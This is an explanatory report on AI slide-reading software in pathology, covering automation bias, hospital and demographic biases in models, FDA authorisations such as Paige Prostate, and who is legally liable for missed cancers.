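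Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up alert for low-confidence results but haven't tested it. They also didn't test the software without the confidence score, so the score may have prevented other errors. A warning does at least need to be visible without a click. In *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), pathologists could open a card explaining each of the software's suggestions, including its confidence. On average they opened the card for about 15% of suggestions, and 14 of the 29 who used the software never opened one.

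Gu and colleagues mainly studied whether groups resist bad advice better than individuals. Their participants looked for dividing cells in brain tumours, first alone and months later with AI. Individuals who had been right the first time kept to their judgement against wrong advice 73.5% of the time, compared with 96.4% for majority votes of three. This comparison overstates the groups' advantage, because it includes only decisions that most of the group had got right without AI, which were probably easier. If three people each resisted 73.5% of the time, independently, their majority would resist about 83% of the time. A fairer measure is the share of marked cells that were actually dividing, which rose from 82.4% for individuals to 90.2% for groups of three. The software alone reached 96.1%. Three readings take three times the work, so a laboratory could probably use them only for selected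 cases, such as those where the pathologist and the software disagree.

A laboratory could measure its pathologists' vigilance with planted test cases. If software errs in 2% of cases, and pathologists would have diagnosed 60% of those correctly on their own, only 12 cases in 1,000 show whether they can resist a wrong answer. The laboratory could instead attach wrong results to 50 archived slides with known diagnoses and mix them into the day's work. If its pathologists overruled 35 of them, their true rate of catching such errors would probably be between 56% and 81%. The planted mistakes would have to resemble the software's real ones, since Marzahl and colleagues found that experts let through more of the convincing fakes than the obvious ones. Their experiment shows that planted errors can expose poor checking, but it didn't test whether people check more carefully once they know that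 some errors are planted.

Protected time may help keep pathologists from relying too heavily on the software. *Can Technology Make Pathology More Human?* (Bristow, 2026) reports a warning from David Gibbs, director of the Peninsula Pathology Network in Plymouth, that today's scepticism about AI may turn into overconfidence. If workloads grow and staff numbers don't, Gibbs says, pathologists may lean on the software because they have little choice. Rosbach and colleagues found that people relied on the AI more during the countdown, which supports his concern. But half of the negative consultations happened with no time limit, so extra time is unlikely to be enough unless pathologists use it to check the software's answer against the tissue.

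## When accuracy depends on the hospital or the patient

A pathologist who checks the software against the tissue can catch a mistake on a single slide, but will find it much harder to notice that the software makes more mistakes on one hospital's slides or on Black patients' tumours, because such patterns appear only across hundreds of cases. Researchers have found both patterns.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

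Laboratories differ slightly in how thickly they cut tissue, how pink their eosin stain is and how sharp their scanners are. Pathologists learn to ignore such differences. But training pushes a network to use any feature that separates cancerous slides from benign ones, even a shade of pink that happens to be more common in the cancerous slides. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* explains that the problem is worst when technical features correlate with the diagnosis or the type of patient in the training data.

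Suppose a developer trains a network on 1,000 slides from each of two hospitals. Hospital A is a cancer centre, and 900 of its slides contain cancer. Only 100 of Hospital B's do. A network that learned only to tell the hospitals apart, and called every slide from A cancerous and every slide from B benign, would be right on 1,800 of the 2,000 slides. It would also be right on about 90% of new slides from the same two hospitals, so testing it on those would not reveal the problem. At a third hospital whose slides looked like B's, it would miss every cancer.

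A real network would probably learn something about both the disease and the hospital, and combine them roughly like this:

odds of cancer = odds from the tissue × odds from the hospital

Hospital A supplied nine in ten of the cancers but only one in ten of the benign slides, so the network multiplies the odds of cancer by 9 if a slide looks like A's and divides them by 9 if it looks like B's. If the cells alone give odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of cancer, the network should report cancer. The odds rise to 36 to 1, or 97%, if the slide looks like A's. If it looks like B's, they fall to 4 to 9, or 31%, and the network reports the same tissue as benign.

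Leaning towards benign makes some sense at hospital B, where cancer is rarer. It becomes dangerous when the software is used at a hospital where the slides look like B's but cancer is more common.

Many researchers train and test pathology software on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive to which more than 140 institutions contributed. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), each code for a slide's source stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a network that can recognise the source has also found the cancer type. Howard and colleagues described hospital signatures in the archive's slides in 2021. According to a summary of that work and later research in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026), networks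 can identify the hospital that submitted a slide even after researchers have standardised the colours. If the same hospitals supply both the training and the test slides, the software will appear more accurate than it will be elsewhere.

The hospitals in the archive also differ in the race and age mix of their patients, so a network that can identify the hospital can partly infer these traits.

### FAIR-Path and unequal accuracy

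In 2024 Vaidya and colleagues tested software that classified breast and lung cancers and predicted a mutation in brain tumours. Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* reports that the software's performance varied with patients' race, age and type of insurance. Foundation models narrowed the gaps but did not close them. Cells don't show who pays for treatment, so the gap by insurance must come from something associated with insurance, such as which hospital patients attend or how advanced their cancer is when they arrive.

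In a study published in *Cell Reports Medicine* in December 2025, a team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard Medical School tested four pathology models on slides of 20 cancer types from many institutions. Accuracy differed by self-reported race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, according to the school's own account (Caruso, *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples*). The models had trouble distinguishing types of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and types of breast cancer in younger patients.

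Yu's team proposes three causes for the gaps in accuracy. The training data included fewer samples from some groups. Some cancers are also rarer in certain groups, which could explain why gaps remained when sample sizes were similar. The models may also identify cancer types by the visible effects of mutations, which works less well in groups where those mutations are uncommon.

Yu also says that the models infer patients' demographics from the slides and rely on that information for diagnosis. Chen and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that a gap in accuracy doesn't prove that a model used race, sex or age. Too few training samples could produce a gap even if the network couldn't infer race.

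They did find that slides often contain demographic information that a model could use. They trained networks to predict sex, age group and self-reported race using 1.3 million H&E slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. The table gives AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Predicted from the slide | Average across organs | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.828 | 0.970 (stomach) | 0.594 (pancreas) |
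| Age group | 0.733 | 0.882 (breast) | 0.545 (pancreas) |
| Self-reported race | 0.662 | 0.793 (skin) | 0.526 (pancreas) |

Mount Sinai stains and scans its routine slides centrally, so differences between laboratories are unlikely to explain much of this. Differences in diagnosis don't explain most of it either, since comparing only patients with similar diagnoses lowered the average AUCs by about 0.01 to 0.02. The researchers don't know which features the networks used or why sex is so easy to predict from stomach tissue. Pigment may help the networks predict race from skin. Race was the hardest of the three to predict, and in many organs the signal was weak.

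To reduce the gaps, Yu's team developed FAIR-Path, which adds a contrastive step that trains the model to separate cancer types and play down differences between demographic groups. The model should then assign similar numbers to a lung adenocarcinoma from a Black woman and one from a white man, and different numbers to a squamous cell carcinoma from either patient.

Caruso reports that FAIR-Path reduced the disparities by around 88%, which would shrink a gap of 10 percentage points to just over one. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* gives the figure as "up to 88.5%", which would make it the best result, not the typical one. A smaller gap is an improvement only if accuracy rises for the group with less accurate readings, because the gap would also shrink if the software got worse for everyone else. Still, the result suggests that developers can greatly reduce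 unequal accuracy without first collecting a perfectly balanced set of slides. Yu's team has yet to find out how large the gaps are in other countries, or whether they affect patients' health.

### Lymph nodes in Linköping

Software can lose accuracy in a new hospital for reasons that have little to do with stains. In *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues (2022) studied a Dutch program for finding breast cancer in lymph nodes, which had been trained on slides from five centres. They tested it at Linköping University Hospital in Sweden on sentinel nodes, which it was designed for, and on nodes from axillary dissections, in which the surgeon removes as many nodes as possible from the armpit. They then added local slides to the training data and retrained it.

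The lesion score in the table is the share of deposits the program found, averaged over false-alarm limits ranging from one per four healthy slides to eight per healthy slide.

| Test slides | AUC, original | AUC, retrained | Lesion score, original | Lesion score, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON16 contest | 0.969 | – | 0.838 | – |
| Linköping, sentinel nodes | 0.929 | 0.972 | 0.744 | 0.774 |
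| Linköping, axillary dissections | 0.898 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.758 |

The lower AUC on Swedish sentinel nodes could be due to chance. It also disappeared when Jarkman and colleagues left out lobular cancer, which looks different from the most common type of breast cancer. The AUC was then 0.992 in Linköping and 0.976 on the contest slides. Lobular cancers made up about a third of the Linköping test slides but only 12% of the contest's. The drop was therefore probably due to the type of tumour rather than the new hospital. The AI would presumably have done badly on lobular cancers in the Netherlands too, but there were too few of them to lower the average as much.

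The fall in the lesion score on axillary dissections was statistically significant. Many of these patients had already had an operation, which leaves dying fat and reactions to foreign material in the armpit, and the program wrongly flagged both as cancer. On 259 healthy slides it raised 9,088 false alarms, or about 35 a slide. After retraining that included extra examples of healthy tissue it had wrongly flagged, it raised 327, or 1.3 a slide.

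That improvement is probably overstated, because the 259 slides seem to come from the same 24 patients who supplied the healthy axillary slides for the rest of the study, and the researchers used some of those slides for retraining. But the original program's 35 false alarms per slide would have made it useless for these patients, even though they had the same disease in the same part of the body as the patients it was built for.

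### Do foundation models still recognise the hospital?

The Linköping program was a conventional network trained for one task. Pathology foundation models learn from far more slides, so one might expect them to depend less on a single laboratory's practices.

In January 2025, pathology models' outputs still depended heavily on which institution a slide came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 image patches covering five cancers and five institutions in the public archive. For each patch, they found the 50 others that the model represented most similarly, then counted how many showed the same cancer and how many came from the same institution. Virchow2 was the only model for which same-cancer matches outnumbered same-institution matches, by a ratio of 1.2 to 1. For Phikon-v2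 the ratio was 0.74, and a simple classifier added to the model could identify the institution with 99% accuracy but the cancer with only 83%. When a classifier based on Phikon-v2 got the cancer wrong, more than 95% of the closest misleading patches came from the same institution as the misclassified patch, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

PathoROB, a larger test published in June 2026, covers 20 foundation models and slides from 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed it with the company Aignostics and others, reports that the models' features revealed the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, software called a plainly malignant patch normal because it came from a hospital that the software associated with healthy tissue. The test's robustness index ignores neighbouring patches that match in both disease and hospital, or in neither,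 and compares the rest:

index = same disease, other hospital / (same disease, other hospital + other disease, same hospital)

A model unaffected by the hospital would score close to 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports scores from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models. The lowest-scoring model groups patches by hospital slightly more often than by disease.

A model may be able to identify the hospital without this affecting its diagnoses. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, tested for this effect directly using two slides from each of 2,875 people with bowel cancer, one prepared and scanned in Britain and the other stained in Norway and scanned on five machines. They trained add-ons for eight foundation models to classify patients by expected survival, then compared the results for different images of the same patient. The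 classifications agreed in 90% to 93% of pairs with six of the models, about 86% with Phikon-v2 and about 80% with Hibou-L. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in the tissue, since the British and Norwegian sections were different slices of the tumour, but scores also varied between scans of the same slice.

Henriksen and colleagues then penalised the add-ons during training for giving different results on different scans of the same tissue. Agreement rose above 95% for six of the eight models, and the forecasts were at least as accurate as before. On another task, predicting spread to lymph nodes, Virchow2's AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.73 and agreement from 83% to 97%. Before the change, the add-ons had apparently been using differences between scanners that did not help prediction.

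Other researchers have adjusted the foundation models themselves. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the average PathoROB index of ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87. In *Contrastive fine-tuning*, researchers trained seven models to match images of the same spot in tissue that had been stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. Phikon-v2's index rose from 0.470 to 0.836 and Virchow2's from 0.861 to 0.909. However, the probabilities from several of the models became less reliable.

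Larger and more varied training sets also seem to be reducing the problem without special remedies. BIFOLD found that the larger models trained on more diverse slides did best, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested models on images chosen to differ from those used to train their add-ons. The AUC of the better foundation models fell by about 0.07 on average, while that of older or smaller networks fell by up to 0.36.

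Making the models larger seems to be helping less and less, though. Yajnik and colleagues found little gain beyond roughly 300 to 600 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and some of the largest models did slightly worse. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* suggests that the variety of the training data matters more than the amount. A hospital that buys software built on a recent foundation model can expect to lose less accuracy than Linköping might have feared in 2022, but none of the 20 models in PathoROB was free of the problem.

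### Tissue from another patient

Sometimes the misleading feature is tissue from another patient. Laboratory staff float cut sections on warm water before lifting them onto glass, and a fragment left behind by one patient's sample can end up on the next patient's slide. Pathologists call these fragments floaters.

A floater can badly distort a slide's score. If the slide score is the highest tile score, a benign slide whose own tiles score no higher than 0.30 is classified as cancer when a stray tile scores 0.95. Attention weighting may not prevent this, because an odd-looking tile can attract a large share of the weight. With 60% of the weight on the stray tile and the rest on tiles averaging 0.10, the slide still scores 0.61. Even a benign fragment could distort the score if it came from an organ the software had never been trained on.

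A pathologist has a good chance of catching this error on the slide, because the fragment usually lies apart from the rest of the tissue and may clearly come from another organ. If in doubt, the laboratory can cut another section from the block or compare the fragment's DNA with the patient's. But the pathologist has to look at the tissue that the software flagged. Someone who sees only the label "suspicious", or who never opens the slides the software has sorted, would not know that the result came from another patient's tissue.

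### What a pathologist cannot see in single cases

Unequal accuracy leaves no such trace, because a missed cancer looks the same in a Black patient as in anyone else, and the pathologist may not know the patient's race. Suppose software finds 95% of cancers in one group and 85% in another. No pathologist could notice that gap from memory, however carefully they checked each slide. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, a hospital would need about 140 confirmed cancers from each group. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of its patients, the hospital would need about 1,400 cancers in total, each confirmed independently of the software.

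Someone has to collect and count the results, which is a different kind of oversight from reading slides. This can start before the software goes into use, with a test on the hospital's own archived slides. The Linköping results show why a single overall figure isn't enough. The test needs enough cases of each tumour type and each kind of operation to show where the software fails. It also needs to be large, since software that finds all 100 cancers in a test could still have a miss rate of up to 3%.

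Once the software is in use, a hospital can count the software's errors separately by patients' age, sex and race, though small hospitals would have to pool their figures. Chen and colleagues ask researchers to break down their results the same way where they have the data, and at least to state which patients they studied. Some cases also need an independent check, such as IHC or a second reading by someone who hasn't seen the software's result, to reveal any of its errors that the pathologist didn't notice.

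The software needs a separate check on each new scanner, because the AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, can fail to show that it has begun to miss cancers. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) explains that when laboratories rescan slides on another machine, the AUC stays largely the same but the scores shift. For example, two cancers might score 0.80 and 0.55, and two benign slides 0.40 and 0.20. If the new scanner lowers every score by 0.10, the cancers still rank above the benign slides, so the AUC is still perfect. But the second cancer now scores 0.45, and the software misses it if the threshold is 0.50.

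The laboratory can catch this by scanning the same slides on both machines and counting how many change category. For stains, *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) describes how to alter images to match measured staining conditions and see how the software's results change. If the scores have shifted, the laboratory may need a new threshold, which is safer to set using local slides with known diagnoses. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models* warns that methods for resetting a threshold without diagnosed slides rely on assumptions that a change of scanner can break.

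## Who is responsible for an AI-assisted diagnosis

In September 2021 the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, the first AI software it had approved to point pathologists to cancer they might have overlooked. The agency accepted that the software would sometimes miss a cancer or flag a harmless gland, and relied on the pathologist to catch both kinds of error. The pathologist also signs the report, so a patient harmed by an undetected error is likely to sue the pathologist first.

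### Paige Prostate and the prescribed order of reading

The authorised version does less than the one the English hospitals used. It flags suspicious slides and marks one spot on each, but it doesn't grade or measure the cancer. Under the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, the pathologist examines the whole slide and settles on a diagnosis before turning the software on. If they have already recognised cancer, they don't need to do anything more. If they chose "no cancer" or "defer" and the software has marked a spot, they look again, starting there. They can order a stain or ask a colleague, but they must not base the final diagnosis on the software alone.

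This is a second read. The English hospitals later let pathologists open the result whenever they liked, which would depart from the American instructions.

The FDA based its decision largely on a reader study. Sixteen American pathologists, 14 of them generalists, read 527 slides from different patients, reading each slide first without the software and then immediately with it. They could answer "cancer", "no cancer" or "defer for more information". The table shows how the average pathologist classified the 171 slides that contained cancer.

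| Answer | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 129.3 | 137.1 |
| Defer | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| No cancer | 18.0 | 5.4 |

The FDA counted a deferral as a positive answer, since it leads to further tests. On that basis, sensitivity rose from 89.5% to 96.8%, a gain of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 11.4), and specificity barely changed. The share of cancers that pathologists identified outright rose less, from 75.6% to 80.2%. When the software led them to reconsider a cancer they had missed, they changed their answer to "defer" about four times in five.

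The gain would be smaller in practice. The company had chosen about half the cancer slides because the tumour measured at most half a millimetre. The pathologists could not order stains, and since they did the aided reading straight after the unaided one, a second look might have revealed some cancers without any software. Two pathologists with low initial scores gained 24 and 19 points, while the other 14 gained 5.3 on average. The FDA expected a benefit "substantially lower than 7.3%" per patient, because a man usually has 12 to 14 biopsy cores and often has cancer in several of them.

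In its news release, the FDA named two protections against wrong results. The software only supplements the pathologist's own reading, and a qualified pathologist, who knows the patient's history and can order more tests, also uses their judgement. That judgement is a somewhat stronger check because pathologists have to form an opinion before they see the software's result. In the study, the average pathologist changed fewer than one of the 171 cancer slides from "cancer" or "defer" to "no cancer" after seeing the result. This is encouraging, but it is partly because the software is seldom wrong. On a separate set of slides, the software alone missed 5.5% of cancers.

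### What the FDA has authorised since

IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) counts 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in September 2026, but very few of them read pathology slides. Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) counts seven programs that analyse whole-slide images as of April 2026, four of them tools from 2004 to 2009 for scoring IHC stains. The table lists the three newer programs, as well as the cervical system Genius and a breast cancer program that the FDA cleared in May.

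| Product | FDA decision | What the software does | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate | September 2021 | Marks a suspicious spot on a prostate biopsy | Read the whole slide first and make the diagnosis |
| Genius Cervical AI | January 2024 | Selects suspicious cells from a smear | Interpret the images |
| Galen Second Read | January 2025 | Rechecks prostate biopsies already called benign | Make the first diagnosis and review every flag |
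| ArteraAI Prostate | July 2025 | Forecasts spread and death from prostate cancer | Diagnose the cancer first and interpret the forecast |
| ArteraAI Breast | May 2026 | Forecasts the course of breast cancer | Diagnose the cancer first |

None of these systems may issue a diagnosis without a pathologist or, for smears, a qualified cytologist. None has a permission equivalent to the one that let AutoPap dismiss smears in 1998. According to the FDA, laboratories must not use Galen Second Read, made by the Israeli company Ibex, to rule out cancer or to skip the usual examination of slides. CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025), which uses a different name for the product, reports that the software revealed a 13% rate of missed cancers in a validation study. A check on benign diagnoses could therefore be valuable, though pathologists still have to decide whether each flag is right.

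The restriction applies to this whole class of software. eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, the federal regulation for the class, requires the label to describe the program as an adjunct and tell users to carry out their complete standard evaluation of the slide as well. A company can use Paige Prostate as a precedent for another assistant, as Ibex did, but software that replaces the pathologist's reading would need a new kind of authorisation.

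No such authorisation seems close. Weston, in *Pathology*, lists recent clearances by the FDA's most common route, none for a newer program that searches slides for cancer. One is for Leica software that checks scan quality (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products*, 2026). The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to Paige PanCancer Detect, which looks for cancer in many organs (pharmaphorum, *Paige's cancer detection AI gets FDA breakthrough status*), and to a Roche system for scoring a stain (Roche, 2025). Breakthrough status speeds up the review but doesn't permit clinical use.

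American laboratories also use tools that aren't on the list. Laboratory rules let them offer tests they have developed themselves, as Artera does with its hormone prediction. In March 2025 a federal court struck down an FDA rule that would have brought most such tests under the agency's control.

### Signing and suing in the United States

CLIA, the federal law on laboratories, also governs who signs tissue reports. Its regulations require the person who authorises an electronic signature to have examined the tissue and made the diagnosis. Software therefore cannot sign, and a pathologist who approved a machine's diagnoses without looking at the slides would also violate the rule. Of the changed roles described at the start, the rule obstructs only the supervision of machine diagnoses.

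The laboratory director is responsible for whether the laboratory's tests work. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) notes that the FDA classifies Paige's system as "high complexity", the CLIA category with the strictest staffing requirements. A laboratory that modifies an FDA-authorised test has to establish the test's accuracy itself, rather than just confirm the company's figures. A laboratory that switched Paige Prostate to a concurrent read might have to do this.

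Companies also use their labels to assign responsibility to the pathologist. According to Innolitics, the label for AISight Dx, a slide-viewing program, makes it "the responsibility of a qualified pathologist" to ensure good images and to go back to the microscope where necessary. Such wording helps a company defend itself, but a court still decides who was at fault.

A patient who sues a pathologist for malpractice must show that the pathologist took less care than a reasonably competent colleague would have taken, and that this caused harm. Missing a cancer is not negligent in itself. If the pathologist is an employee, the hospital or laboratory is usually liable for their negligence too, and the patient can sue it directly for poor training, unsafe workloads or a badly installed program.

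Suing the software company is harder. The patient generally has to prove that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. The company can argue that it had a duty to warn the pathologist rather than the patient, that no test is perfect, and that it published its error rates. FDA approval may also help the company. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the strictest form of approval blocks many claims under state law, but in 1996 it had allowed claims over a device cleared by the most common route. The FDA authorized Paige Prostate through a third route, De Novo, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. The law is less settled for devices authorized this way.

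### What mock jurors made of it

American juries often decide malpractice cases, and the best evidence on how AI would affect their decisions comes from radiology. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* describes a 2025 experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, in which 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The scenarios varied in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality. When the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist.

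Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that radiologists who miss an abnormality the AI found could be worse off than if they had missed it without AI. Jurors were less severe when the AI had missed it too. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that they were also less severe when they knew how often the AI was wrong. A juror who hears only that the AI found the abnormality may not realise how many false alarms the radiologist had rightly dismissed.

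A follow-up by the same team tested whether the order of reading affected jurors' judgments. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that nearly 300 mock jurors considered the same missed brain bleed, which had caused irreversible damage. Almost 75% found a failure of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. With about 150 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points.

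If jurors think the same way about pathology, the reading order the FDA prescribed for Paige Prostate protects the pathologist as well as the patient. But a second read takes time, which is why one of the English hospitals gave it up. Nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce blame when the AI has missed the abnormality (AJMC, 2026). The percentages are also a poor forecast of verdicts, even in radiology, because people judging a written summary don't hear expert witnesses or deliberate for days.

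### The rules in the European Union

In the European Union, national law determines who may sign a pathology report and when a doctor is negligent, while EU law governs the software. The diagnostics regulation (IVDR) puts software for diagnosing cancer in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent body must assess it before sale. Some products that entered the market under the older, looser rules may stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their makers have met certain deadlines.

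Because class C software needs this outside assessment, the EU's AI Act treats it as high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for diagnostic software, and for AI in other products that already have their own safety laws, to 2 August 2028. It postponed the duties for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring to 2 December 2027.

From then on, developers will have to design the software so that people can understand its limits and overrule it. Under the Act, those people must also be aware of automation bias. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to staff with the necessary training, authority and support. The Act does not define how much time counts as support, so a hospital could name a trained pathologist as overseer and still leave them 19 seconds a slide, as in Utrecht. Software already on sale by August 2028 will mostly be exempt unless its design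 changes significantly.

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and, unlike the 1985 directive it replaces, expressly includes software. A patient won't have to prove that the company was careless, only that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes full proof excessively difficult, they can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when the patient shows that it is likely.

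Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, an AI company's liability to the patient isn't reduced if a pathologist also made a mistake, although the company may recover part of the compensation from the hospital. The directive doesn't cover the pathologist's own negligence. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew them in 2025.

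### One missed cancer, four ways

Suppose a man has a prostate biopsy, and one slide contains a cancer 0.4 millimetres across. The pathologist reports the biopsy as benign, and two years later the cancer has spread. Whoever he sues, he has to show that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome. This can be difficult because doctors safely leave many small prostate tumours untreated. The rest of his case depends on what the software reported and how the pathologist used it.

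If the software flagged the cancer and the pathologist dismissed the alert, the patient would sue the pathologist and the hospital. The software's log would show the exact spot it flagged, and the patient's lawyers would ask why nobody ordered a stain. Galen Second Read produces this kind of record by design, since it flags only cases that a pathologist has already called benign. The pathologist's best defence is the false-alarm rate. In Utrecht, a specialist who dismissed an area the software had outlined was right nearly every time. The company faces little legal risk unless it designed the alerts so badly that users could not be expected to check them.

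If the software instead missed the cancer and the pathologist agreed with it, the pathologist can't use the software as an excuse, because its label requires a complete reading of the slide. But they can argue that competent colleagues would have missed the cancer too. In the FDA's study, pathologists working without the software called about one in ten cancer slides benign. The patient could also bring a claim against the company, though one miss doesn't prove a defect in software with a published miss rate of 5.5%. The claim would be stronger if the software often missed that type of tumour and the company knew but didn't disclose it. In Europe, the patient could ask the court to order the company to disclose its test results.

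The third possibility is that the pathologist first suspected cancer, then changed the diagnosis to benign because the software found nothing. This looks worst for the pathologist, who gave up the right answer. It also departs from the FDA's instructions for Paige Prostate, which describe changing a diagnosis only towards greater suspicion. The patient could add a claim against the company for failing to warn about automation bias, and under the new European directive the pathologist's mistake would not reduce what the company owed. Proving any of this requires a record of the first opinion. After a concurrent read there may be none, and the case would then look the same as one in which the pathologist and the software both missed the cancer.

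Finally, the pathologist may not have used the software, even though the hospital had it. The company would not be liable, since its product played no part in the diagnosis. Innolitics' 2026 survey found that most American laboratories still make their diagnoses from glass slides, so not using the software is unlikely to be negligent in itself. But common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm whose forecast they could have heard by radio, even though few tugs carried reliable sets. The patient's claim would be stronger if the hospital's policy was to run the software on every benign biopsy and the pathologist had skipped it.

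As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known lawsuit over a cancer missed with AI slide-reading software, and no confirmed case of such software harming a patient. This is only mildly reassuring, because few laboratories use the software, a missed cancer can take years to come to light, and many malpractice claims end in confidential settlements.

### Blame for errors that nobody could catch

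Pathologists might reasonably object that their signature makes them answerable for errors they had no real chance of catching. When the software was wrong in the lung trial, pathologists working alone were usually wrong too. No pathologist can check an ArteraAI forecast by eye or detect unequal accuracy from single cases. In principle, negligence law protects them because it requires reasonable care, not perfection. But defending a lawsuit is costly even for a doctor who wins, and jurors judge the diagnosis already knowing that the spot on the slide was cancer.

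The usual reply is that human review is a real check only if one person is responsible for the diagnosis. If pathologists could blame the software for a missed cancer, they would have less reason to search the tissue themselves, and the company could blame the pathologist. Gaffney and Mirza (2025) argue in *Pathology in the artificial intelligence era* that only pathologists should set the thresholds that decide which cases a person reviews, because software that could raise its own threshold might gradually remove pathologists from decisions for which they are still responsible. The FDA has partly addressed this risk for Paige Prostate by authorising a fixed version that does not keep learning in use.

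The argument for holding the pathologist responsible is convincing when the pathologist could have seen the cancer with enough time. It is much weaker when the software is less accurate for some patients than for others or uses a bad threshold, because the company and the laboratory can test for these problems and the pathologist can't. Blaming the pathologist for them would not make anyone look harder at a slide, and it would give the company and the laboratory less reason to fix them. Holding the company responsible also doesn't have to excuse the pathologist. Under the new European directive on product liability, the company can owe the patient full compensation for a defect while the pathologist remains liable for negligence.

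If jurors punish doctors more for wrongly overruling AI than for wrongly agreeing with it, as the mock-juror results suggest, the safest course for a pathologist is to agree. When the software draws a hundred false outlines on a specimen, the pathologist might order a stain for every doubtful one. When it finds nothing, the pathologist might drop a suspicion that deserved a stain. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by having pathologists record a brief reason for dismissing a serious flag, and by keeping figures on how often the software is wrong. Those figures would also be useful in court.

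## What has changed in pathologists' work and training

Most American pathology practices have no slide-reading software because they don't scan their slides. In a 2025 survey of 378 practice leaders, only 26% said their practice scanned slides, according to the College of American Pathologists' *How Many Practices are Using Digital Pathology?* (2026). Of those practices, 57%, or 15% of all practices in the survey, used the scans for primary diagnosis, the reading that leads to the patient's report.

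### Scanning and AI outside the trial hospitals

In a 2024 survey, 28% of practices scanned slides, up from 20% in 2022, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Download CAP's Latest Pathology Workforce and Economic Trends*. The apparent fall since then probably doesn't reflect a real decline. A sample of 378 can be off by four points either way, and the College sends one survey to individual pathologists and the other to a single leader in each practice.

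Some laboratories own a scanner but rarely use it for diagnosis. *Pathologists' user experience in the era of digital pathology* reports a survey in Jordan in which about 70% of participants had a scanner but only 10% used digital slides in routine diagnosis. Sevim and colleagues cite an international survey in which 57% of 127 laboratories had adopted digital pathology by 2023, including laboratories that use it only for research. Even Johns Hopkins, a leading American cancer centre, has been scanning only tens of thousands of the close to a million slides it produces each year. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *From Glass to Digital Using AI to Reimagine Cancer Pathology* describes a plan to scan a million slides a year within five years.

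There is no reliable count of laboratories that use AI on patients' slides. In March 2026 the Royal College of Pathologists (2026), the British professional body, was still asking its members how they used it. In the United States the share can hardly exceed the 26% of practices that scan slides, and it is probably well below that. For *Perspectives on Reducing Barriers to the Adoption of Digital and Computational Pathology*, Bessen, Alexander and colleagues (2025) surveyed 63 American pathologists and laboratory directors and found that laboratories would have substantial difficulty providing AI image analysis if doctors required it today.

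Most of what researchers know about daily use comes from university or teaching hospitals in places like Utrecht, Oxford, Coventry and Bristol. Their laboratories are unusual, and in the American survey, scanning was also more common in academic hospitals than elsewhere. *Practical implementation of AI in a non‐academic, non‐commercial Pathology laboratory* covers an ordinary laboratory, and its team knew of no earlier report on how pathologists use AI day to day. In Britain, Davies (2026) writes in *Introducing our theme* that histopathology departments already use AI, and gives the example of a hospital trust that tried Ibex's software on breast slides.

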